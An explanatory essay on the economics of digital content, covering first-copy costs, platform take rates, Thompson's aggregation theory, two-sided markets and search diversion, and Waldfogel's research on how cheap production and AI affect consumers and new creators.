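# Aggregators and creators: who captures the value when digital content becomes cheap to make

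## How digital goods are made, sold and paid for

Digital goods are products delivered as data, such as songs, e-books, films, video games and phone apps. Creators are the people and firms that make them for sale or for an audience, including musicians, authors, game studios and software developers. Between about 2000 and 2020, digital goods became much cheaper to make and release, especially music and games, and creators put out far more of them. Over the same period, a few companies became intermediaries between creators and buyers: Spotify in music, Apple and Google in phone apps, and Valve in PC games, through its online store Steam. Economists and industry analysts still disagree about who gained most from these changes, and the debate has revived now that generative AI is lowering the cost of making text, pictures, music and code.

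### The first copy and the next one

Any digital good has a first-copy cost, such as that of writing the book, recording the album or programming the game, and a marginal cost, which is the cost of supplying one more copy or serving one more user. Both can be large for a physical product, but the marginal cost of a digital one is close to zero. In *Digital Economics*, Goldfarb and Tucker treat replication as free and add that digital technology also makes it cheaper to search for things, move them, track people's behaviour and verify who they are.

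If the first copy costs F and each further copy costs c, the average cost of n copies is F/n + c. An album with F at $1 million and c at zero costs $100 per buyer if 10,000 people buy it and $1 per buyer if a million do. Once sales have covered F, nearly all further revenue is profit, so a few hits can pay for many failures.

A rival who copies the album pays none of F and can sell it for pennies. Copyright deals with this by giving the creator a monopoly over the work, which allows a price above marginal cost. As de Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Waldfogel (2024) explain in *Intellectual Property and Creative Machines*, people who value the work, but at less than its price, then go without it, although serving them would cost nothing. The law allows this loss so that creators still have a reason to make new work. Napster, a file-sharing service that appeared in 1999, gave listeners a way around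 copyright, and US recorded-music revenue then fell by more than half.

The fall in F is easiest to see in music. Under the old model, a record label found an artist, paid for the recording and a video, got the songs onto the radio and shipped discs to shops. The economist Waldfogel (2017), in *How Digitization Has Created a Golden Age*, cites an estimate of $1 million for a new artist's album under this model. The estimate comes from the record companies' international trade body, which had some interest in a high figure, but the contrast would remain even if the true figure were much lower. By the time Waldfogel was writing, an artist could make a passable recording with a cheap microphone and a computer, and put a song on Apple's iTunes store for about $10. Apple's GarageBand, which runs even on a phone, does the job of a recording studio, according to Waldfogel (2022), in *Digitization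 and Its Consequences for Creative-Industry Product and Labor Markets*. The two figures don't cover the same things, though, because the $1 million included promotion, while the $10 pays only for a place in the catalogue and doesn't bring listeners.

In games, one big expense was the engine, the software framework that handles functions such as graphics, collisions and sound. *License to Build*, an article from a University of North Carolina law journal, describes licences that cost anywhere from thousands to millions of dollars, which kept the best engines in the hands of large studios. In March 2014 Epic Games began offering its Unreal Engine for $19 a month plus a 5% royalty. A year later Sweeney (2015) announced in *If You Love Something, Set It Free* that Epic was dropping the monthly fee and would charge the 5% only after a product's first $3,000 in each quarter. Unity, another popular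 engine, was free for studios whose projects grossed under $100,000 a year. Epic has since raised its threshold, and the terms in Epic Games' *Licensing* set the royalty at 5% of lifetime revenue above $1 million. A game that grossed exactly $1 million in one year would have owed Epic about $49,000 under the 2015 terms and would owe nothing under the newer ones.

Getting a game onto Steam also became easier. Under a scheme called Greenlight, customers voted on which games Valve should admit. Valve replaced it in 2017 with Steam Direct, an open submission system. It considered fees from $100 to $5,000, according to bit-tech's *Valve sets Steam Direct publishing fee*, and chose the lowest. Under the rules in Steamworks' *Steam Direct*, a developer files identity and tax paperwork and pays $100 per game, which Valve returns once the game has made $1,000. Newcomers must wait 30 days before their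 first releases, and a review takes one to five days. Reviewers check that the game runs and does nothing harmful, but they don't judge its quality.

Getting noticed did not become cheap in the same way. Waldfogel's 2017 paper grants that promotion "remains a challenge" even while listing the new outlets for it: radio gives broad exposure to about 300 artists a year, and the review site Metacritic covers about 1,000 albums. Against that, musicians and labels were adding around 60,000 tracks a day to Spotify in 2021, according to the CMA's *Music and streaming final report*. (The CMA, or Competition and Markets Authority, is Britain's competition regulator.)

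### From creator to user

Two companies usually stand between a creator and a user. A label (in music) or a publisher (in games and books) puts up money, markets the work and takes a share of what it earns. A platform, a service where creators and users meet, then shows the work to users and collects what they pay. Creators can do without the label or publisher. Cheap distributors now place independent musicians' tracks on the streaming services, and a game studio can deal with Steam directly. It is much harder to do without the platform, because that is where the users are.

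Platforms also control most of discovery, which is how users find works through search, charts, playlists, store pages and recommendations. Most major music services carry more than 75 million tracks, so a catalogue would be nearly useless without these tools. Both algorithms and human editors build the playlists on streaming services.

Some platforms are aggregators, a term from the analyst Ben Thompson's newsletter, Stratechery. Stratechery's *Defining Aggregators* describes an aggregator as a company that has a direct relationship with its users, serves each extra user at almost no cost, and attracts suppliers who join on its terms because the users are already there. A company must meet all three conditions. Apple's iPhone business does not, because every phone costs money to build, while Apple's App Store more or less does. Spotify is harder to classify. It has the users, but no streaming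 service can do without the catalogues of the three major labels, Universal, Sony and Warner, so it is a stretch to say that those labels join on Spotify's terms.

A platform's take rate is the share of users' spending that it keeps. *Game refunds & the hidden costs of 'getting to net' on Steam* (Carless, 2020) shows where the take rate sits among the other deductions by tracing the money from a game with $1 million of gross sales, using typical figures from a portfolio of real titles. The last row below adds a publisher, using the median split in contracts with an advance (money the publisher pays up front to fund development). That median comes from GameDev Reports' *Voyer Law*, which draws on a law firm's study of more than 100 agreements from 2017 to 2025.

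| Step | Deduction | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| Gross sales on Steam | | $1,000,000 |
| Refunds and chargebacks | $90,000 | $910,000 |
| Sales taxes | $85,000 | $825,000 |
| Steam's 30% | $247,500 | $577,500 |
| Publisher's half | $288,750 | $288,750 |

Steam takes 30% of net revenue, which Valve calculates after taxes, returns and chargebacks. The $247,500 is therefore 30% of $825,000, and just under 25% of the headline $1 million. Games that have earned more than $10 million get better terms.

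The bottom row overstates what many studios receive, because publishers nearly always recoup, or take the advance back out of the game's earnings. The median advance in the law firm's sample was $300,000. If the publisher recoups out of the developer's half, that $288,750 doesn't cover the advance, and the studio gets nothing beyond the advance, which it has already spent. If the publisher instead takes its $300,000 off the top and splits the rest evenly, the studio gets another $138,750. The wording of one clause can therefore shift more than half as much money as Steam's entire cut. Few outsiders see such clauses, but the publisher Outersloth has made its contract public. Wagner's *outersloth makes publisher contract public* gives the terms as an even split until the publisher has recouped and 85/15 afterwards.

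Music streaming subscribers pay a flat monthly fee, and the service divides part of its revenue among rights holders according to their share of all streams. According to the *Executive summary* (2022) of the CMA's study, out of every £10 of British streaming revenue in 2021, the services kept £3.20, the owners of recordings received £5.30, and the owners of the publishing rights (the music and lyrics) received £1.50. Artists signed to the major labels had an average royalty rate of around 26%. At that rate, the £5.30 splits into about £1.40 for the performer and £3.90 for the label, which has to cover its own costs from its share. The CMA's rule of thumb is that 12 million streams in a year earn an artist about £12,000, or a tenth of a penny per stream.

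### Four measures of who gains

Arguments about platforms often conflate the share of spending a platform keeps, the number of platforms, and income inequality among creators. These can move in different directions, and British music streaming is a good example.

The streaming services' share of revenue, or take rate, fell from 41% in 2008 to 32% in 2021, and the gain went mostly to songwriters and their publishers. This happened even though the market has few sellers. Spotify, Amazon, Google and Apple together accounted for at least 95% of UK streaming revenue in 2021, including YouTube. The number of platforms is therefore a poor guide to what they charge, at least where the suppliers are also large. The three major labels account for over 70% of UK streams, and the CMA thinks that rights holders like these have strong bargaining positions. A low take rate may still do little for creators,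 because an artist can lose far more to a label's contract than to the streaming service.

Success is also unequal among creators. In 2020, the top 0.4% of artists accounted for over 60% of UK streams. A small minority has always done best in recorded music, and the CMA attributed the pattern mainly to listeners' tastes and the large number of artists rather than to weak competition. The Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality, is 0 when everyone has the same and close to 1 when one party has nearly everything. In a 2022 chapter, Waldfogel reports coefficients of 0.94 for films, 0.94 for television series and 0.81 for books. These are rough estimates because they measure the audiences of works rather than people's incomes, and they use stand-ins for sales, such as the number of IMDb users who rated each film. The book figure also covers only titles that reached a bestseller list.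 Waldfogel also finds that the total earnings of American creative workers rose while the average per worker fell. Part of that fall may reflect changes in who counts as a creative worker, for instance if more people do the work part-time.

None of this includes the buyers' gain, or consumer surplus, which is the difference between what they would have been willing to pay and what they did pay. Someone who would give £15 for a month of music and pays £9.99 has a surplus of £5.01. Sales records don't show what people would have been willing to pay, so economists have to infer the surplus from how people buy. One well-known estimate, which Waldfogel cites in the 2017 paper, is that American readers gained $1 billion a year from the wider choice of books at online shops, because a local bookshop might stock 50,000 titles and Amazon a million.

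On this measure, British streaming does well. The price of an individual subscription fell by more than 20% in real terms between 2009 and 2021, while the catalogue grew. Partly for that reason, the CMA decided against a full market investigation, which it thought was unlikely to release more money for creators. A musician and a listener could accept all the CMA's figures and still disagree about whether the market works.

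### Four views, and what each implies for AI

Much of the disagreement about who gains is about what stays scarce once works are plentiful. The media analyst Shapiro, in *What If All Media is Marketing?*, argues that when something becomes very cheap to make, its price falls towards marginal cost and the value moves to scarce complements, the things people use alongside it, such as concerts for recorded music. AI may repeat this pattern more strongly, though unevenly. In 2024, de Rassenfosse and colleagues judged that it had cut the cost of creating works much more than the cost of developing them into finished products.

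Thompson argues that aggregators capture the value because users have endless works to choose from, and the company that helps them choose can set the terms. If he is right, a flood of AI-made works should strengthen the aggregators, and their take rates should hold or rise.

Waldfogel is the leading proponent of the view that cheaper production benefits consumers and new creators. He argues that it leads to more attempts and that, because nobody can reliably predict hits, some of them will be works that a label or publisher would have turned down. On this view, AI should raise consumer surplus, and newcomers should account for a growing share of hits.

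Others expect the owners of hits and catalogues to keep the value, since users mostly choose works they already know. Music more than a year old made up 86% of UK streams in 2021, and older games brought in most of Steam's $11 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026, according to TechSpot's *Steam just made $11 billion in the last 6 months* (2026). This view implies that AI will lead to a very large number of new works that hardly anyone opens, and to higher prices for famous names and old catalogues.

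The remaining view is that the money goes to whoever the law lets set the terms. In August 2026 Apple (2026) announced new business terms for apps in the European Union, which it said resolved its disagreements with the European Commission. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Apple caves on EU App Store fees to end the DMA fight* that the commission on in-app purchases there dropped to 26% from 1 October. The DMA is the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the largest platforms. On this view, the same AI tools would enrich different parties in different countries, depending on what each country's law lets a platform charge and forbid.

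## The case that aggregators capture the value

Before the internet, whoever controlled distribution held the strongest position in most media markets. A newspaper owned the presses and delivery routes in its city, so writers who wanted readers and advertisers who wanted customers both had to deal with it. In *Aggregation Theory* (Stratechery, 2015), Ben Thompson argued that the internet had shifted the strongest position to whoever has the users.

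### Thompson's argument

Thompson divides a consumer market into suppliers, distributors and users. A company earns unusually high profits either by monopolising one of these or by combining two in a way that rivals can't match. The second idea comes from the business scholar Clayton Christensen, who held that profits go to the company that integrates parts of an industry, and move when a rival breaks up that combination and builds a different one. Before the internet, distributors usually integrated with suppliers, because there were far fewer suppliers than users and it cost too much to deal with users one by one. Book publishers controlled authors, and television networks bought programmes to fill airtime that only they had.

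The internet made it free to send a digital good to one more person, and nearly free to open an account for that person and take payment. Anyone could now distribute their work, so users had far more on offer than they could look through, and help finding something good became the scarce service. Users gather where that help is best, suppliers follow them, and the added supply makes the service more useful. Suppliers also become interchangeable. Someone looking for a puzzle game in an app store may be content with any of several hundred, so developers depend on a store that can do without any one of them.

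Thompson's 2017 essay sets three conditions for an aggregator. One is that making the product, delivering it and handling the sale must cost almost nothing for each extra user, which rules out Amazon's own retail business because it has to ship boxes. An ordinary company wins its keenest customers first, then pays more and more to attract each new one. An aggregator pays less and less, because its existing users attract suppliers, and each new supplier gives other people another reason to join. Thompson therefore expects markets with aggregators to tend towards a single winner.

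In the same Stratechery essay, Thompson sorts aggregators by what they pay for supply. Level 1 aggregators buy it, as Netflix buys shows. Level 2 aggregators don't buy it but pay to bring on each supplier, as Uber does when it checks drivers and their cars. Level 3 aggregators pay nothing for supply. Website owners rearrange their pages at their own expense to rank well on Google, and social network users post for free. Thompson also puts the app stores at Level 3.

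An aggregator's level affects who gains. Netflix has to outbid rivals for a show that viewers want, so the show's owner keeps part of the value. A platform that already has thousands of puzzle games doesn't have to bid for another. Steam is close to Level 3 because developers do the paperwork and pay the $100 fee, although Valve's staff spend some time on each review.

### Who pays on a two-sided platform

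Economists had worked out much of this mechanism more than a decade earlier. They call it a cross-side network effect: more users make a platform worth more to creators, and more creators make it worth more to users. The platform's first problem is that neither side wants to join without the other. Rochet and Tirole's *Platform Competition in Two-Sided Markets* (2002) showed that such a platform has to choose both how much to charge in total and how to divide that charge between the two sides, which is called its price structure. Game console makers treated gamers as a loss leader and earned their money from developers, through royalties on each game and fees for development kits. PC operating system companies did the reverse, charging users and giving developers tools and support.

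How a platform divides its fee between users and creators affects how many transactions happen. Suppose a transaction is worth between $0 and $10 to a user and between $0 and $30 to a creator, with every value in each range equally likely, and the platform wants $10 per transaction. If it charges each side $5, half of the users and five-sixths of the creators are willing, so about 42% of possible transactions happen. If it charges creators the whole $10, every user and two-thirds of the creators are willing, so about 67% happen. The platform still collects $10 per transaction but gets 60% more transactions.

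Shifting charges from consumers to creators helps an aggregator only if creators can't pass those charges on. Rochet and Tirole (2005), in *Two-Sided Markets*, define a market as two-sided when shifting part of the charge from one side to the other, with the total unchanged, changes the volume of transactions. If sellers can adjust their prices to cover the charge, it makes no difference who formally pays. So for a $20 game whose developer sets the price freely, it hardly matters that Steam takes its 30% from the developer rather than the buyer, though the size of the cut still matters a great deal. Who pays does matter for free apps, for music under a flat monthly fee, and wherever a platform forbids creators to charge less elsewhere.

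Platforms can compete hard with each other and still charge creators heavily when each user is on only one platform (single-homing) and creators sell on several (multi-homing). The economist Mark Armstrong, quoted in Belleflamme and Peitz's *Platform Competition* (2018), named this combination a competitive bottleneck in 2006. Each platform has a monopoly over access to its own users, because creators can't reach them anywhere else. But platforms must compete for users, so they spend much of what they earn from creators on low or zero prices for users.

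Suppose two app stores have no users in common, and a developer would earn $100,000 from each store's users before paying its charge. If store A raises its charge from $30,000 to $60,000, the developer still does better by staying, because leaving would mean losing the remaining $40,000. Listing on store B doesn't help, since the developer already sells there. But if half of A's customers also shop at B and would buy the app there, leaving A costs the developer only $50,000 in sales, so A can't charge more than that. A platform's power over creators therefore depends on how many users stick to one store, which researchers can measure.

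Belleflamme and Peitz warn that the bottleneck does not always mean high fees. In their model where each buyer and seller joins only one platform, a seller's fee equals the cost of serving that seller, plus a margin that grows with how different the platforms are, minus the benefit that the seller brings to each buyer. With a cost of $5, a margin of $20 and a benefit of $15, the fee is $10. If the benefit were $30, the platform would pay sellers $5 to join. When they let sellers join both platforms, they find that buyers, sellers and platforms can all end up better off. One reason is that a seller who can join both weighs joining each platform against staying out, rather than against joining the other, so a platform may have to cut its price to attract hesitant sellers. This helps explain why PC software developers pay operating system makers so little, even though most developers write for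 several systems and most users have only one.

In a content flood, the number of new works grows much faster than spending or attention. The fee formula suggests that this gives a platform a reason to raise its fee, or to stop lowering it, even if the competition it faces doesn't change. The model treats every seller as equally valuable to buyers, but in a store that already has 10,000 puzzle games, the next one adds almost nothing. The platform then has little reason to keep the discount it once gave to attract developers.

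### Data and crowding

Thompson argues in a 2020 essay that Google's search improves as people use it more, because users in effect grade its results each time they click on one. The models above leave out this feedback loop. A store can learn in the same way from what its customers view, buy and abandon, and a newcomer with few customers has little to learn from. He gives reasons for this effect but doesn't measure it. The size of the advantage depends on how quickly extra data stops being useful. If a store can learn nearly as much from a million customers as from a hundred million, a much smaller rival can catch up.

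The evidence on crowding is better. When users find works by browsing lists, each new work can push others out of sight, and its creator has no reason to consider this effect. In March 2014 Google Play, the app store on Android phones, replaced its 6 categories of games with 18 and left its other categories unchanged. *Consumer Product Discovery Costs, Entry, Quality and Congestion in Online Markets* (Ershov, 2021) uses the change as a natural experiment, comparing games with other apps before and after. When Google split the old "Card & Casino" category, which had mixed slot machines with solitaire, downloads rose more for casino games, the smaller group, than for card games. Action games gained more than the more numerous arcade games after a similar split. Both results suggest that works do better when they share a category with fewer others.

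Developers responded, and the number of new games appearing each month rose by 34% relative to other apps. The games' quality, measured partly by user ratings, fell. Ershov (2024) concludes in *Variety-Based Congestion in Online Markets*, the published version of the study, that more apps in the market directly reduce downloads per app. According to the American Economic Association's *Product variety and congestion effects online* (2024), the new categories and added variety would have been worth nearly $70 million a year to American users without congestion, but congestion took away almost half of that.

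So users still benefited overall. Crowding was also unusually severe in the store the study covers, because Google Play's search tool was unreliable at the time and 58% of Android users in one survey said they found apps through general browsing. Better search and personal recommendations have probably reduced the problem since then. But Google chose the new layout, and developers could only respond to it. As works multiply, a visible place in the store becomes more valuable, and the store's owner decides who gets it.

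### What the platform gains when works multiply

A platform can do well while most of its suppliers do badly. If users spend S on a platform with N creators and a take rate of t, the platform earns tS and the average creator earns (1−t)S/N. Suppose that cheaper tools triple the number of creators and that the added choice raises spending by 20%. In the last column, the take rate also rises from 30% to 35%.

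| | Before | Three times the creators, 20% more spending | The same, with a higher take rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending (S) | $100 million | $120 million | $120 million |
| Take rate (t) | 30% | 30% | 35% |
| Creators (N) | 1,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Platform's income | $30 million | $36 million | $42 million |
| All creators' income | $70 million | $84 million | $78 million |
| Average creator's income | $70,000 | $28,000 | $26,000 |

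In the middle column the platform gains 20% and the average creator loses 60%, although the take rate hasn't changed. This fall in the return to each work is known as dilution. The average falls unless spending grows as fast as the number of creators, N, but the platform's income doesn't depend on N. The platform therefore has little reason to turn away a new work that brings in any extra spending, even if nearly all of that work's sales are taken from other creators.

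The same column also contains evidence against Thompson's view. Creators as a group gained 20%, the same percentage as the platform, so the division of money between them did not change. The average creator is not necessarily worse off either. If the cost of making a work also fell by 60%, from $70,000 to $28,000, the average creator broke even both before and after the flood. One would expect average income to fall when cheaper tools let more people in, even on a platform that charged nothing.

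The aggregator captures a larger share of the value only if its take rate, t, rises. In the last column, the rise adds $6 million to the platform's income, leaving it 40% above where it started, and costs the average creator another $2,000. Dilution accounts for the remaining $42,000 of the creator's $44,000 loss. With numbers like these, a creator who blames the platform's commission for a shrinking income may be mostly wrong.

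A platform can also raise its real take rate while keeping the official one at 30%. If each of the 3,000 creators pays the platform $2,000 for ads in its store, the platform collects the same $6 million and the average creator is left with the same $26,000. This spending is hard to avoid in a crowded store, because creators who don't buy ads sink further down the lists. Any test of whether platforms take more than they used to has to count both commissions and what creators spend on promotion there.

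In an essay excerpted in Equitable Growth's *Must-read*, Thompson predicts that, other things being equal, a market of this kind ends with one aggregator that has all the users and all the suppliers. He expects the aggregator's power to grow once its rivals are gone and suppliers have no other buyer. Users stay because everything is there, and the quality of the service, which first attracted them, matters less.

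### Why a platform might hide what users want

Thompson's account begins with a company that wins because it is best at discovery, but that company may not always provide the best discovery it can. In *Why Do Intermediaries Divert Search?*, Hagiu and Jullien (2007) describe how supermarkets put milk and bread at the back so that shoppers walk past everything else, and how the eleventh result of a Google search is harder to reach than a sponsored one on the first page. They call this search diversion. In their analysis, the intermediary always wants each step of a search to be easy for the user, but may want the user to take more steps than necessary.

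*Search Diversion and Platform Competition* (Hagiu and Jullien, 2013) gives a simple version of this argument. A user wants one product, worth u, and looking at each product the platform shows takes time and attention worth c. The platform shows an unwanted product first with probability λ, so a search takes (1+λ)c on average, and users for whom that exceeds u give up. The platform earns 1 each time someone sees the wanted product and π each time someone sees the unwanted one, so its revenue per searcher is 1+λπ.

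Diversion reduces the number of searchers in two ways, because some people never visit and some visitors give up. If values of c are spread evenly across their range and some people would stay away even without diversion, the number of searchers is proportional to 1/(1+λ)². Suppose the unwanted product pays the platform four times as much as the wanted one, and revenue without diversion is 1. If the platform diverts half of its users, only 44% as many people search, but each brings in 3 on average, so revenue rises to 1.33, the most it can earn. If it diverts everyone, revenue is 1.25. If the unwanted product paid at most twice as much as the wanted one, the platform would do best with no diversion.

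Competition doesn't reliably stop platforms from diverting users. When platforms are close substitutes, they divert less than a monopolist would, but when they differ moderately they can divert more, since users are harder to attract and each platform tries to earn more from those it has. Platforms that charge users for access have less reason to divert them than platforms that can't. By this reasoning, a subscription music service should divert its listeners less than a free service funded by advertising, though it may still gain by steering them towards tracks that cost it less.

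### Objections, and Thompson's replies

The blogger Lyall Taylor objected in 2019 that none of this is new. Some points in a supply chain have always earned more than others, and the more concentrated side wins, as Carnegie did in steel and Rockefeller in oil. Thompson's reply, *The Problem with “Aggregation Theory”, Demand at Scale, Supplier Power and Value*, accepts most of this but points out that Carnegie and Rockefeller controlled supply. Customers were too many and too scattered for anyone to control until the internet made it possible to deal directly with each of them at almost no cost. The closest older parallel he finds is Walmart, whose hold over shoppers in smaller towns let it dictate terms to suppliers, but it had to build a shop in every place it wanted to serve.

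Taylor's best example was music, because of the three major labels' hold over the streaming services. Thompson agreed, and conceded that the 2015 essay had neglected how fragmented suppliers need to be before an aggregator can arise. He gave this as a big reason why Spotify is not Netflix. The concession makes the theory more accurate, but also brings it close to Taylor's simple claim that the more concentrated side wins.

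In 2020 the law professor Tim Wu attacked the theory's assumption of zero costs. He compared it to economic models of the 1960s, but said that economists had presented those as models. He argued that real companies win in many other ways. Amazon built warehouses and a loyalty scheme, and Google made itself harder to leave. Wu also asked why Google paid Apple billions of dollars to be the iPhone's default search engine if the best product wins anyway.

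Thompson answered that "zero" refers to the cost of serving one more user, which is consistent with Google's enormous fixed costs. Amazon's shops were never aggregators by his definition. He also noted that the grocery chain A&P peaked at about 15% of its market and Walmart reached a similar share of a larger one, while Google had 88% of American searches. He granted that the default status Google pays Apple for matters. The agreement covered about 36% of American searches, which he valued at $26.9 billion of revenue, so losing a quarter of those searches would cost Google $6.7 billion a year. He supported the US government's lawsuit against Google over such agreements, but he argued that Google was dominant before it made them.

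The one-quarter figure is Thompson's assumption, and the argument depends heavily on it. If so many people would use another search engine just because it was preinstalled, the quality of the service can't be the only reason users gather in one place. The 88% share is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the contracts helped produce it.

Another worry is that the theory only describes winners after the fact. The companies in the 2015 essay, including Google, Facebook, Uber and Airbnb, were already successful or becoming so, and it is easy to find something that winners have in common. If a company turns out to have little power over its suppliers, a defender can say that it was never an aggregator. Thompson's defence is that he set out the conditions in 2017 and doesn't apply the theory to everything. He treats Disney as the opposite of an aggregator because it succeeds by making things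 that people can't get elsewhere. This defence works only if one checks whether a company meets the conditions before looking at its profits.

### What would count against the theory

Streaming services' share of British music streaming revenue has fallen, but this can't settle whether Thompson's amended theory is right, because the theory doesn't predict that services win when suppliers are as concentrated as the major labels. PC games, phone apps and self-published books are better tests because most of their suppliers are small. If take rates in those markets, including what creators pay for promotion, fell for years without any court or regulator forcing them down, that would be strong evidence against the theory. Its prediction of a single winner could also fail if several platforms of similar size shared a market of small suppliers for a long time.

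User behaviour can also test the theory. When a studio pulls a popular game from one store and sells it in another, its players may follow or buy something else. If they follow, they are loyal to the game, and the store mostly just handles payment. The theory would also be weaker if most users first heard of works from friends, videos or reviews and came to the store only to pay. If a store still kept 30% in that case, the reason would be something other than discovery, such as its control of the device or the rules it imposes on sellers. For most of its history, Apple's App Store was the only place where iPhone owners could get apps, so its commission is weak evidence of how well it recommends them.

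Thompson himself has doubted that abundance will always help aggregators. In late 2023 he wrote in Stratechery that the internet had removed the cost of distributing content and AI was now removing the cost of producing it. One of his examples was a marketer who boasted of turning a list of a competitor's web pages into 1,800 AI-written articles, which drew 3.6 million visits in 18 months. Google had relied on an open web that others filled for free, and Thompson thought it might have to produce its own answers if it could no longer trust what it found there. A larger supply helps an aggregator only while it can still tell good works from bad ones. If users left the big platforms because the flood of content had made them useless for finding anything, the argument that abundance strengthens aggregators would fail.

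## The case that cheap production benefits consumers and new creators

A surge in new content can lower the average creator's income and still benefit consumers. Since 2011 Joel Waldfogel, with several co-authors, has argued that roughly this happened to music, books, films and television once digital tools made them cheap to produce. He reasons that because hits are unpredictable, each additional release is another chance at one.

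### Gatekeepers and their mistakes

A record label deciding whether to back an album has to guess what it will earn. In the 2017 paper, Waldfogel writes the guess as y′ = y + ε, where y is the album's true revenue and ε is the label's error. The label releases the album if y′ exceeds T, the cost of releasing it. Suppose T is $1 million and a singer's album would earn $1.5 million, but the label expects $600,000 and turns the singer away. If digital tools cut T to $100,000, the singer can release the album anyway, and it outsells many that the label chose.

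If labels could predict sales perfectly, a fall in the cost of making an album from $1 million to $100,000 would add only albums that earn between those amounts, all of them less popular than the weakest album on sale before. Listeners would gain a little from the wider choice. But sales are hard to predict. The screenwriter William Goldman said of Hollywood's forecasting that "nobody knows anything", and only about 5–10% of new creative products earn more than they cost.

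The gain to listeners depends on how poorly labels predict which albums will succeed. Suppose labels release 100 albums a year, of which 5 succeed, and lower costs lead to 200 more. If the labels had been choosing at random, the extra albums would succeed at the same rate and add 10 successes. If the labels were good judges and only 1 in 100 of the albums they rejected could succeed, the extra albums would add 2.

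Waldfogel calls this the random long tail, to distinguish it from the long tail that Chris Anderson popularised in a 2006 book. Anderson argued that obscure products were growing in importance relative to hits because online shops can stock everything, giving consumers access to more existing works. Waldfogel's argument is about works that nobody would have released at the old cost. It can hold even if hits earn as large a share of revenue as ever, so long as some of them come from people the gatekeepers would have rejected.

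### The 100th-best work

*AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) offers a simple way to compare a small set of new works with a large one. It defines quality as whatever makes people buy a work, and treats each new work's quality as a random draw from a bell curve. When creators release 1,000 works, the 100th-best is at the edge of the top 10%. When they release 2,000 from the same curve, the 100th-best is at the edge of the top 5%, so it is better, although the average work is not.

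Cheaper tools may also let in weaker works and lower average quality. The table shows the resulting quality of the best works, in standard deviations (the usual unit of spread) from the old average.

| | 1,000 works | 2,000 works, same average | 2,000 works, average down 0.3 | 2,000 works, average down 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average work | 0 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| 100th-best work | 1.28 | 1.64 | 1.34 | 1.14 |
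| 10th-best work | 2.33 | 2.58 | 2.28 | 2.08 |

When the average falls by 0.3, the 100th-best work still improves but the 10th-best gets worse. Works become rare so quickly towards the top of a bell curve that doubling the number of attempts improves the very best only a little, and a modest fall in the average cancels the gain. In Reimers and Waldfogel's own illustration, the number of works grows from 200,000 to 1 million while the average drops by 0.5. The 20,000th-best work improves from 1.28 to 1.55, but the 200th-best slips from 3.09 to 3.04. They found a similar pattern among AI-era books, where the top 200 new titles in a category each month did not improve but lower-ranked ones did.

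How much users benefit depends heavily on whether the improvement reaches the top works. Economists often value a catalogue with a logit model, in which each person picks one option or nothing. Each work j has an average appeal δⱼ, where zero means that it appeals as much as buying nothing, and consumer surplus per person is proportional to ln(1 + Σe^δⱼ).

For a catalogue of ten works, each with an appeal of 0, the sum is 10 and surplus is proportional to ln 11, or 2.40. Adding 100 weak works, each with an appeal of −5, raises this to 2.46, a gain of about 2.5%. Adding a single hit with an appeal of 3 instead raises it to 3.44, a gain of 43%. Matching the hit would take almost 3,000 of the weak works.

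In this formula, surplus never falls when the catalogue grows, because it assumes users can look through everything without effort. Ershov's study of Google Play found that crowding does make searching harder. The logit model can therefore show that weak works do users almost no good, but not whether they do harm.

### What cheaper recording was worth to listeners

Aguiar and Waldfogel (2018), in *Quality Predictability and the Welfare Benefits from New Products*, put a dollar value on the increase in new music. The number of new releases had tripled between 2000 and 2008, so they estimated what American listeners would have lost in 2011 if only a third of that year's new songs had come out. The size of the loss depends on which songs make up that third.

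They estimated each song's appeal from its market share, using download sales in 17 countries and a nested logit model, which allows songs to be closer substitutes for each other than for buying no music. They then predicted the appeal of each new American song from what a label could have known in advance, such as the artist's earlier sales, the genre and which of some 13,500 labels was releasing it. They fitted the forecast on 2010 data to avoid hindsight, and it explained about a third of the variation in how the 2011 songs did.

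Removing the two-thirds of new songs with the worst forecasts, about 90,000 songs, cost listeners $10.09 million in consumer surplus. Removing the two-thirds that actually sold worst, which labels with perfect foresight would have refused, cost only $0.51 million. The first figure is the value of the random long tail and the second is the value of the conventional long tail, so the random long tail was worth about 20 times as much in this market.

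That ratio hardly moves when Aguiar and Waldfogel change how closely songs substitute for one another, but it is sensitive to how well labels can forecast. When they gave their model an artificial hint about each song's true appeal, so that it explained 43% of the variation rather than 32%, the ratio fell to 7.6. Labels may know more than the model does, because their talent scouts hear demos and watch concert crowds, and that information shows up in sales data only through the label's decision to sign the artist. The true ratio may well be closer to 7.6 than to 20, which would still leave the random long tail much the larger of the two.

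Waldfogel repeated the comparison with simpler methods in the 2022 chapter and found ratios of 12.9 for television, 8.6 for books and 3.8 for films. The ratio was lowest for films because their audiences were the easiest to forecast. Facts such as the budget, genre and cast explained 57% of the variation in film audiences, compared with 21% for books and 11% for television. Goldman's line fits film, his own industry, the least well of the three, perhaps because the big studios spend so much on sequels.

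The absolute gain in music is small. The $10 million counts only songs released in 2011. Adding the extra songs from earlier years since 2000 brings the gain to about $43 million, in a year when Americans spent $7 billion on recorded music. Losing 90,000 unpromising songs would do listeners little harm, because they would still have over 2 million others. Aguiar and Waldfogel trust the ratio more than the dollar figures, and they suspect that Apple and other sellers priced songs low to sell devices, in which case the true gain is larger. But even twice the gain would be little more than 1% of spending, which is modest support for calling the period a "golden age".

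The conventional long tail was also smaller in music than in books. Tracks outside the 100,000 best sellers made up less than 5% of sales in 2011, while books outside the top 100,000 made up about 40% of sales in 2000. Anderson's claim about the growing importance of obscure works therefore applied to a much smaller share of sales in music.

### Music after Napster

As revenue collapsed after Napster, record companies warned that investment in new music would dry up. Waldfogel (2012), in *Copyright Protection, Technological Change, and the Quality of New Products*, found no fall in the quality of new music. He built three indices of music quality by release year, going back to 1960.

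One index combines a few dozen critics' lists, such as *Rolling Stone*'s 500 best albums, and tracks how much acclaimed music came out each year. The other two use radio airplay and the gold and platinum awards for high sales. Songs get less airplay and sell fewer copies as they age, so these two indices compare the use of each year's music with what its age would predict. If radio stations in 2008 played songs from 2003 more than they usually play five-year-old songs, 2003 counts as a good year.

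All three indices rise in the 1960s and decline after about 1970. After Napster, the critics' index is flat and the other two rise sharply. In *Even the losers get lucky sometimes*, Aguiar and Waldfogel (2016) found a similar rise after 2000 in digital sales data from 17 countries. Critics and buyers disagree about whether music improved after Napster, but neither group's judgments support the claim that it got worse.

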